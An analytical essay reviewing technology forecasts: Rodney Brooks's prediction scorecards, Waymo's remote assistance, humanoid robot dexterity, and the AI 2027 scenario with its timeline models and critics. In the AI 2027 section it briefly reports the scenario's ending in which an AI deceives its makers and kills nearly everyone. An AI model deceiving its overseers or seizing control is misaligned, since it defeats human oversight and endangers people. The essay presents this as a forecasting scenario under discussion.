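Brooks's prediction about the "next big thing" looks like his best. He wrote in 2018 that someone was already working on it and that papers about it existed. The crucial paper on the transformer, the network design behind language models, had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

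Full marks are generous, though. Brooks was right that something big would arrive in those years, but he expected it to go beyond deep learning. Language models are deep learning, and Brooks describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. He had also expected that by 2020 the popular press would be declaring the deep-learning era over.

Brooks graded his prediction about conversation more strictly. In January 2026 he wrote that language models still lacked a proper memory of past events and a coherent understanding of people's lives. Some chatbots save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones, so another judge might have given him at least half credit.

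The home robot has not appeared, even as a prototype. Some household robots navigate well on one floor, but Brooks knew of none that could handle both clutter and even a single step. He does not count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and too limited to be useful in a home.

In mid-2026 Brooks described his dates of 2030 and 2035 for a home robot product as "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated such a robot. A delay can't falsify a prediction that something will happen *no earlier than* a given date, but Brooks seems to treat these dates partly as estimates of when the robot will arrive. If so, he is right to worry. By his own rule of thumb, a robot needs at least ten years of improvement after a lab demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, so a reliable home robot could not arrive before the late 2030s.

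The robot dog prediction will be harder to judge, because "seems as faithful" has no agreed test. Some owners might feel that way about a talking robot long before 2048, and Brooks would then have to decide whether they were right.

### Self-driving taxis as a test

Self-driving cars are the best test of Brooks's method, because other people made rival predictions at the same time. He has kept a list of 20 forecasts by industry executives from 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. In January 2025 he noted that Tesla's chief executive had promised fully self-driving cars "next year" for the eleventh year running.

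Brooks did far better than the executives on how fast robotaxi service would spread. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, operated in five US cities at the end of 2025. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo admitted riders gradually at first, but by October anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio could use the app, according to Waymo (2026).

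Waymo would need 36 more cities before 2028 to reach the 50 that would prove Brooks wrong. He ruled this out because he expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities, which would require fivefold growth in a single year. The margin is now smaller, since Waymo multiplied its cities by 2.8 in about eight months, and another increase of that size would take it to 39. His prediction will probably hold, but perhaps not by much.

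Brooks's prediction about a single city has gone worse. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted". In the same scorecard he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer, but differ from what their promoters had promised. By 2026 he said he wanted to claim accuracy in such cases.

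Brooks's main objection is that Waymo's cars are not really driverless, because people in a control centre help them. How much this matters depends on how often people intervene. In 2025 he cited reports that they did so every one to two miles, and a year later he put it at every few miles.

Waymo's staffing makes the 2025 figure hard to believe. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If the cars had needed help every one to two miles, each helper would have received a new request every 11 to 21 seconds. A helper might be able to answer quick yes-or-no questions at that rate, but not handle anything more difficult.

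California's regulator has published a much lower number. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. At that rate, each helper would handle fewer than two stops an hour. The regulator may not count requests that a car makes without stopping, so the total number of requests could be higher.

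Brooks's complaint about secrecy is better supported. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote help can also affect safety. Waymo says its helpers only give advice, which the car can reject, but federal investigators found that one car illegally passed a school bus after relying on a helper's incorrect information.

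During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. They sent so many requests at once that the replies fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Waymo's service depends on human helpers, but it still counts as an example of what Brooks predicted. Driverless taxis were expected to save the cost of a driver, and using one helper for every 43 cars saves most of that cost, even after Waymo pays people to clean the cars and shut doors that passengers leave open. By that standard, Brooks was too pessimistic by about eight years.

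Brooks has a better defence in the wording of his prediction, which required the taxi to stop wherever the passenger wanted. Waymo still chooses where its cars stop. One night in August 2026, Brooks spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support from inside a Waymo, but the car still left him somewhere other than his house.

### What a "no earlier than" date can prove

Brooks's three tables contain 53 dates. Thirty-six are labelled "no earlier than", six "not in my lifetime" and ten "by", and one has no label. The 42 in the first two groups hold as long as the predicted events don't happen. Someone with no knowledge of robotics could therefore have got all 42 right so far by assuming that nothing on the list would ever happen.

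A prediction that something will arrive no earlier than a given year counts as correct however late it arrives. Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet would arrive no earlier than 2028. In 2026 he marked this correct, while saying that the robot was "much, much further away". Levermore calculated a Brier score for the AI Impacts survey, but nobody can do the same for Brooks because he gives no probabilities.

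A "no earlier than" claim is informative when other people expect the event sooner. In 2018 Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The electric share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Several of his claims about self-driving cars are also informative, because executives had forecast earlier dates.

His "by" claims were riskier, and their record is mixed. He expected an American rocket to carry people into orbit by 2021, and SpaceX did this in 2020. He expected a second company to follow by 2022, but Boeing didn't until 2024. He also expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but by the middle of that year both companies that flew tourists there had suspended their flights. Brooks says he has been slightly too optimistic overall. That is true of the things he said would happen, but he was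 too pessimistic about driverless taxis in San Francisco.

Brooks does not always score his predictions in his own favour. He excluded remote help when judging the service in one city, which protected his prediction, but allowed it when counting towards 50 cities, which made that prediction harder to satisfy. He also called himself "way too optimistic" for saying that cargo would land on Mars no earlier than 2026, although the claim was literally correct. However, "hemming and hawing" can only help him, because it turns an apparent miss into a partial success. Fixed rules and an outside judge would make the scores easier to trust.

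In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade to 2036, on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of artificial neuron, and language models. They will be even harder to score, because they mostly describe trends rather than events. For example, he expects the important competition in language models to be over mechanisms that "keep them boxed in". The proofs that language models found in 2026 give this some support, since checking in Lean made them trustworthy. But the models had also become far more capable, and Brooks does not say how to weigh that against the contribution of the checking.

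### Four time scales

In his August 2026 essay Brooks argued that forecasters confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- *Research.* A new idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- *Hype.* Public excitement can grow within months. In mid-2025 no San Francisco buses carried advertisements for AI agents, and a year later most of the AI advertisements on them were about agents.
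- *Deployment at scale.* Software typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware takes longer.
- *Economic change.* Technologies such as domestic electricity, air travel and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

The distinction is useful because a laboratory breakthrough is weak evidence of how soon factories will change. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls a paper he published in 1985 on how a moving robot can correct its map when it returns to a place it has already visited. A French team presented the same idea at the same conference, and hundreds of people worked on it afterwards, but it took about 30 years to become practical.

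How long a technology took to develop depends heavily on the starting date Brooks chooses. He counts some sixty years of research on neural networks, beginning with the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943. But he also regards the 2017 transformer paper as the key to language models, and ChatGPT appeared only five years after it. Both periods are accurate, though the shorter one is more relevant to someone who wants to know how soon an established method might improve again.

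His figure for software already looks too slow for AI, at least if deployment means use. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week within three years of its release. Brooks's own reasoning helps explain this, since copies of software cost almost nothing and people already had the phones and computers they needed. But companies still have to reorganise their work around AI, which is the slow part in his account, and we can't infer from ChatGPT's popularity how long that will take.

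The claim about 50 years is harder to test, because Brooks does not define what counts as reshaping an economy. Container shipping began commercially in 1956 and had transformed many of the world's ports by the 1980s, though a stricter definition would give a later date. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, so nobody can yet say that AI has broken the pattern.

One reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to 10 years for generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and wanted to live in a special age. Like Zorpette's similar charge, this reply is about motives and doesn't address the evidence on whether adoption is speeding up.

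AI might also spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the work of its own deployment, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that installed them. In Brooks's example of a factory, consultants spend weeks working out how the existing controls operate and designing new ones. AI could shorten that stage considerably, because much of it is reading documents and writing programs. Tradespeople, or robots with enough dexterity, would still have to do the rewiring.

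## Roboticists on humanoid robots and dexterity

Robot dexterity matters far beyond factory wiring because much of the world's work is physical. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that billions of people do such work. Without dexterous robots, AI could match people at every desk job and still leave nurses, cooks and electricians working much as they do now.

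Forecasts of AGI often leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks its monthly panel about AGI that outperforms strong professionals at "non-physical" tasks, and it covered robotics in a separate round of questions. A forecast date for AGI in that sense doesn't predict when robots will be able to work as plumbers.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists use the term Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, for the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates it with the example of picking up a wine glass in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). AI beats people at Go, but to pick up a glass, a robot has to perceive exactly where it is, move its fingertips there and close them in the right way.

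Moravec argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, which people now do without thinking, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but in February Rivière and Denain (2026) judged in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots were still far from assembling a piece of IKEA furniture that was new to them. In the closest attempt they found, at Berkeley, a robot held planks in place while a person drove the screws. We can't infer from the paradox how long such a gap will last, though. Recognising objects was also easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning made it routine.

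### Brooks on touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the humanoid companies would fail. They promise a robot that can take over any manual job without anyone redesigning the workplace. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could earn $30 trillion. Brooks pointed out that a robot able to do any manual job would need hands about as good as a person's.

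Engineers have been working on robot hands since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT used a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common design is still a pair of parallel jaws, which dates from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

Tesla and another humanoid maker, Figure, hope that learning will solve the problem. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and a neural network learns to imitate them. Brooks argued against this roughly as follows:

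1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separated the frequencies, using methods from telephone engineering.
2. Human dexterity depends on touch and on sensing force.
3. Video records neither, and nobody has an established way to record, store and replay touch.
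4. Robots that learn only from video will therefore not become dexterous.

His most vivid evidence for the second premise comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman there took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

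The experiment shows that touch helps a great deal, but the woman still lit the match, using a skill she had learned with touch. A system that never had touch might learn another way. One reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. His reply is a fair answer to companies that promise robots will do every manual job, but a weaker one to a company that would settle for half of those jobs.

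The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Another reader recalled that sceptics once thought no machine could master language from text alone, because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. Language models then mastered it, and Brooks admits he was surprised. Touch may matter more to dexterity than experience of the world does to language, but the absence of touch from video doesn't prove that a robot needs it.

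Brooks wrote that he did not object to robots with other sensors. He praised an MIT experiment in which a person wears a robot hand attached to a glove and controls its fingers, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

Brooks's forecast is much broader than this argument, because it covers robots with any sensors and any kind of training. It is one of five predictions he made in 2025: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He had been a little more hopeful in his 2018 list, where he expected dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040.

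### Why big robots are dangerous when they fall

A humanoid that works among people must also be safe to stand next to. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized one while it walks. People have springy tendons that store energy from one step to the next, but today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors add energy to keep them upright. If they fall anyway, much of that energy goes into fast-moving metal legs.

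The danger from a falling humanoid robot rises steeply with its size. If engineers enlarge every dimension by a factor *s*, the robot's mass grows by *s*³. A robot twice as tall therefore weighs 8 times as much, and because it also falls twice as far, it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks's figure of 8 times the energy is too low because it includes the added weight but not the longer fall.

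Companies can avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robots or by using wheels. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" in fifteen years, many with wheels for feet and simple grippers for hands. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, maker of the humanoid Digit, was more optimistic about legs and called 24 months, or about September 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

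### Goldberg's data gap

Goldberg is less opposed to learning than Brooks is. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) accepted that learning from data would eventually produce general-purpose robots, but asked when.

He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large model of text and images. LeCun's estimate for text alone was about the same.

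Robots need a rarer kind of data, video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. People collect it by remotely guiding a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, again and again, so eight hours of work produces eight hours of data. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

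Goldberg doubted that existing video or simulation would close the gap soon. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat footage. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips but badly for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

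The 100,000-year figure measures the current gap in data and is not a forecast, since data collection is unlikely to stay at its 2025 rate. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. If it doubled every six months, it would take a little over eight. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect that much in 12 years.

But companies will run that many robots only if the robots are useful, and they become useful by learning from data. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough at one job to sell, then collecting data while it works. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from robots that sorted more than 100 million packages. Nearly all of that data is about packages, but a general-purpose robot needs variety as well as quantity.

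Goldberg told UC Berkeley News, in the interview that The Robot Report published, that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years". The data gap makes this believable, but the 10-year figure is his own judgement, and different assumptions about how fast data accumulates give earlier or later dates.

### The case for robot foundation models

Other researchers expect robots to improve the way language models did. They train one large network on broad data, then adapt it to each task with a little extra training. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company attempting the hardest tasks now uses such a "foundation model".

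The companies are relying on different sources of data. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start from models that already handle images and text. 1X starts from a model that generates video, Skild AI from enormous simulations of many kinds of robot, and Generalist AI from recordings of real robots at work.

This approach weakens Goldberg's comparison, because a robot that starts with a language model's knowledge of kitchens doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. There is some evidence that broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model did as well as the single-task models or better on nearly all tasks.

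Physical Intelligence has given the best reply to Brooks so far. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed an "Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence's robots tried tasks from this challenge and succeeded about 52% of the time on average. For most tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. One robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing".

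The robot was about five times slower than a person and had probably trained on that particular lock. A household would not put up with a robot that fails half the time. But Brooks had told a reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks" at any speed, and a 52% success rate is evidence against that claim.

Language models can also supervise robots. Anthropic had them check the movements that a robot-arm model proposed. Even the best supervisors made the arm perform slightly worse overall, but they helped it with tasks it could not do alone.

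### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence task by task in February 2026. The table gives some of the strongest results they found.

| Task | Setting | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items, unloading boxes (Amazon, Boston Dynamics) | Working warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human or faster |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (humanoids at CATL) | Factory | 99%, according to CATL | Human, according to CATL |
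| Plugging in four types of rigid connector | Research experiment | 100% | 27 seconds each |
| Sorting packages (Figure's humanoid) | One-hour uncut demonstration | 95%, according to Figure | About a quarter of human speed |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | Research demonstration | 83% | About a fifth of human speed |
| Tasks from Holson's "Olympics" (Physical Intelligence) | Company demonstration | About 52% on average | About a fifth of human speed, for the key |

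The warehouse robots are not humanoids, and they work in places that people can arrange to suit them. Robots generally do worse in more varied surroundings and on tasks with more steps. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, and they found that companies rarely demonstrate it.

Folding laundry and tidying up are exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's models have done both in homes and with objects that were not in their training data. These results partly address Brooks's complaint in mid-2026 that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways.

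Physical Intelligence's results don't mean that housework is nearly solved. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing Stanford's latest AI Index, that robots failed about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's 52% is compatible with this figure because the company used different tasks and had trained its robots specially for most of them.

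In his essay, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The strongest challenge to this prediction comes from robots at CATL, a Chinese battery maker. They plug in connectors on flexible cables, which twist and sag and are notoriously hard for robots to handle. If CATL's figures are right and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks was wrong within months. But a company can put robots to work before they are profitable, and plugging in connectors on one production line is a small part of what hands can do.

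### Orders, deliveries and factories

Sales of humanoids are growing much faster than their usefulness. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, with most of the recent growth in theme parks, shops and public venues.

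The total number of humanoid robots is uncertain. Qianlong's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026) cites an industry report that attributes more than 40,000 to Chinese companies in the first half of the year alone.

Deliveries are also well behind orders and promises. The Chinese company UBTECH has more than 13,000 orders for a companion robot, according to Qianlong, but expects to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 in 2026. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027, which Musk blamed on the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In December Musk repeated the date for production at scale but did not say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

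At the Humanoids Summit in California in December 2025, Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on robot touch, warned that humanoids had "a very, very big hill to climb" and that much of the research was still to be done. The company benefits if touch turns out to be essential, but Fortune (2025) found widespread scepticism at the event, which was supposed to build enthusiasm.

Even a sudden breakthrough would take years to change the economy. Denain and Rivière imagine that humanoids can suddenly do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them surges. Factories would soon run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

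If factories made 10 million humanoid robots in a year, and each did the work of three people by running almost without a break, those robots would replace 30 million of the world's billions of workers. This estimate leaves out robots that help build more robots, which could eventually make growth much faster. But it suggests that AI could transform office work years before it transforms physical work.

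### What would prove the sceptics wrong

In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. Brooks could accept this forecast without changing his mind, because such a robot could still be clumsy.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has suggested a harder test, in which a robot must complete about 80% of tasks, from spoken or written instructions, in 80% of unfamiliar settings. If a humanoid passed this test with ordinary household tasks before 2035, that would be strong evidence against Goldberg's forecast. It would not settle the matter for Brooks, who is talking about robots that businesses can deploy, because few businesses would keep using a robot that failed at one task in five.

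Brooks's forecast would be wrong if, before 2036, paying customers were using robots that did many kinds of skilled handwork, such as wiring buildings or helping elderly people wash, about as quickly and reliably as people do. His argument about touch would also fail if those robots had learned from video alone, but it would hold if they needed sensitive skin.

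## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives before the year ends. It is a detailed modern version of Good's argument. Slow progress in robotics would not stop AI from automating this research, because the work needs computers rather than physical dexterity. The forecasters also published their code and probabilities, so critics could check those as well as the scenario.

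Kokotajlo had become known for a 2021 blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, compares the post to a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of those years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post appeared, and he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland ranked first in the forecasting programme at RAND, a research organisation.

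### From better coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research as it races a Chinese rival. In March 2027 it has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by December it has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the AI deceives its makers and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

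In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people alone would take to get from each stage of AI development to the next without extra computing power for training. They then estimated how much the AI available at each stage would speed up the work.

| Stage | Date in the story | Model's median (80% range) | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need for the next stage |
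|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: codes as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, but faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 years |
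| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

For example, people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. A constant 25-fold speed-up would cut this to about nine months, and a constant 250-fold speed-up to about four weeks. If the speed-up rises smoothly from 25-fold to 250-fold, the step takes a little under four months, as in the table.

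Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would do the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would go only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They expected larger speed-ups to require AI that also chooses experiments well.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the same reasoning to the later stages. Amdahl's law, which is also behind Thorstad's calculation about bottlenecks, says that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. One reply is that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of research, including the slowest. That would address delays caused by slow thinking, but not those caused by limited computing power. Without more computing power, a superintelligent AI researcher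 would have to make roughly 250 times as much progress as people do with each day of computing. Nobody knows whether that is possible. The forecasters were themselves very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for how long people alone would need for the last step.

### Where the date came from

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder.

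The first extends a trend that METR had measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

The date then depends heavily on two guesses. The first is how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, for which Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The second is whether the doublings will speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, partly because someone who can manage a one-month project may need little extra skill for a two-month one.

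The table below shows the dates that follow from their medians. It leaves out several adjustments, including the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and AI's help with research along the way.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

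The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best people on these tasks in 2026. The forecasters then added time for what the test leaves out, such as very large programs and vague instructions. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and those from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also took part, to about 75. They disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without automatic feedback, which Lifland put at 6 months and FutureSearch at 18. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this kind of method has a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones.

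After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 (80% range 2026 to after 2050), Jurkovic's was 2028 (2026 to 2040), and FutureSearch's was 2033 (2027 to after 2050). The story used 2027, earlier than all three medians, because it was one of the most likely single years in the models, although later years were more likely when taken together. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it moves faster than about four in five possible futures.

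### A physicist examines the model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model, whose code ran to only about 300 lines. titotal (2025) objected mainly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however short it was at the start. If the AI of March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach a ten-year horizon just five months later than in the table.

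Lifland replied that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also think the accelerating curve less likely, because the arguments for it are stronger for long tasks. This is a reasonable defence of giving the curve some probability, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain.

Lifland had already revised the model in May in response to feedback. His median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method, with a new 80% range of 2026 to 2052. It moved from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second, with a new 80% range of 2026 to 2095. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second. Lifland also made the accelerating curve more likely to begin at longer horizons and added uncertainty about its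 rate. titotal thought the new version answered some objections but not most of them.

In December the forecasters admitted a bug in their code that had made the model's median forecast about nine months too early. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, their intended method gives a speed-up of 1.87 halfway to that coder. The code gave 3.06.

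The two sides also disagreed about what a rough model is good for. titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data before anyone acted on the results, and objected to people "basing life decisions" on a toy model. The forecasters thought that theirs was the least bad model available and that publishing it let others correct it. *The practical value of flawed models* defends that use of models but accepts that the curve lacked justification. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

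titotal's criticism of the curve is convincing, but removing the curve does not push the date back by decades. In the table, constant doublings still lead to a superhuman coder by 2031. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also does without the accelerating curve. Both calculations still assume that current trends will continue for years.

### AI as normal technology

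Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as the scenario. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They separate three processes:

- *Methods:* researchers develop new techniques, such as more capable language models.
- *Applications:* companies turn those methods into products that work reliably.
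- *Adoption:* people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working to use the products.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, even though methods can improve within months. They cite, for example, a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Like Brooks, they think forecasters confuse a good demonstration with a finished product.

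Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that OpenBrain in AI 2027 develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from a feedback loop between research and use. If AI has to learn from practical experience in hospitals and offices, slow adoption will also slow its development. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces their emphasis on adoption to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has argued that a country's economic power depends on how widely a technology spreads through its economy.

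The argument is persuasive for medicine and law, where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can test everything in a laboratory. It is weaker for AI research, as is Brooks's case for slow deployment, because a company can speed up that research with its own models.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks, probably by 2028, but thought it might still fail at routine tasks until at least 2029. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

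The picture both camps agreed on looks about right so far. AI has largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, and it still fails at much ordinary work. But the camps agreed only about the years before any runaway acceleration, and they still disagreed about whether one was likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual economic growth, as with earlier technologies.

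### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that these reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. This exaggerates the change, because the old medians were already later than 2027, although the medians had also moved. In the table below, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

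| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The revisions of two or three years were small compared with the ranges of the forecasts. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165.

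Their dates had moved later partly because of a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it estimated a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point.

The forecasts moved earlier again in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's newer results implied faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought would be enough to automate coding from three years to one. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032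 to mid-2030.

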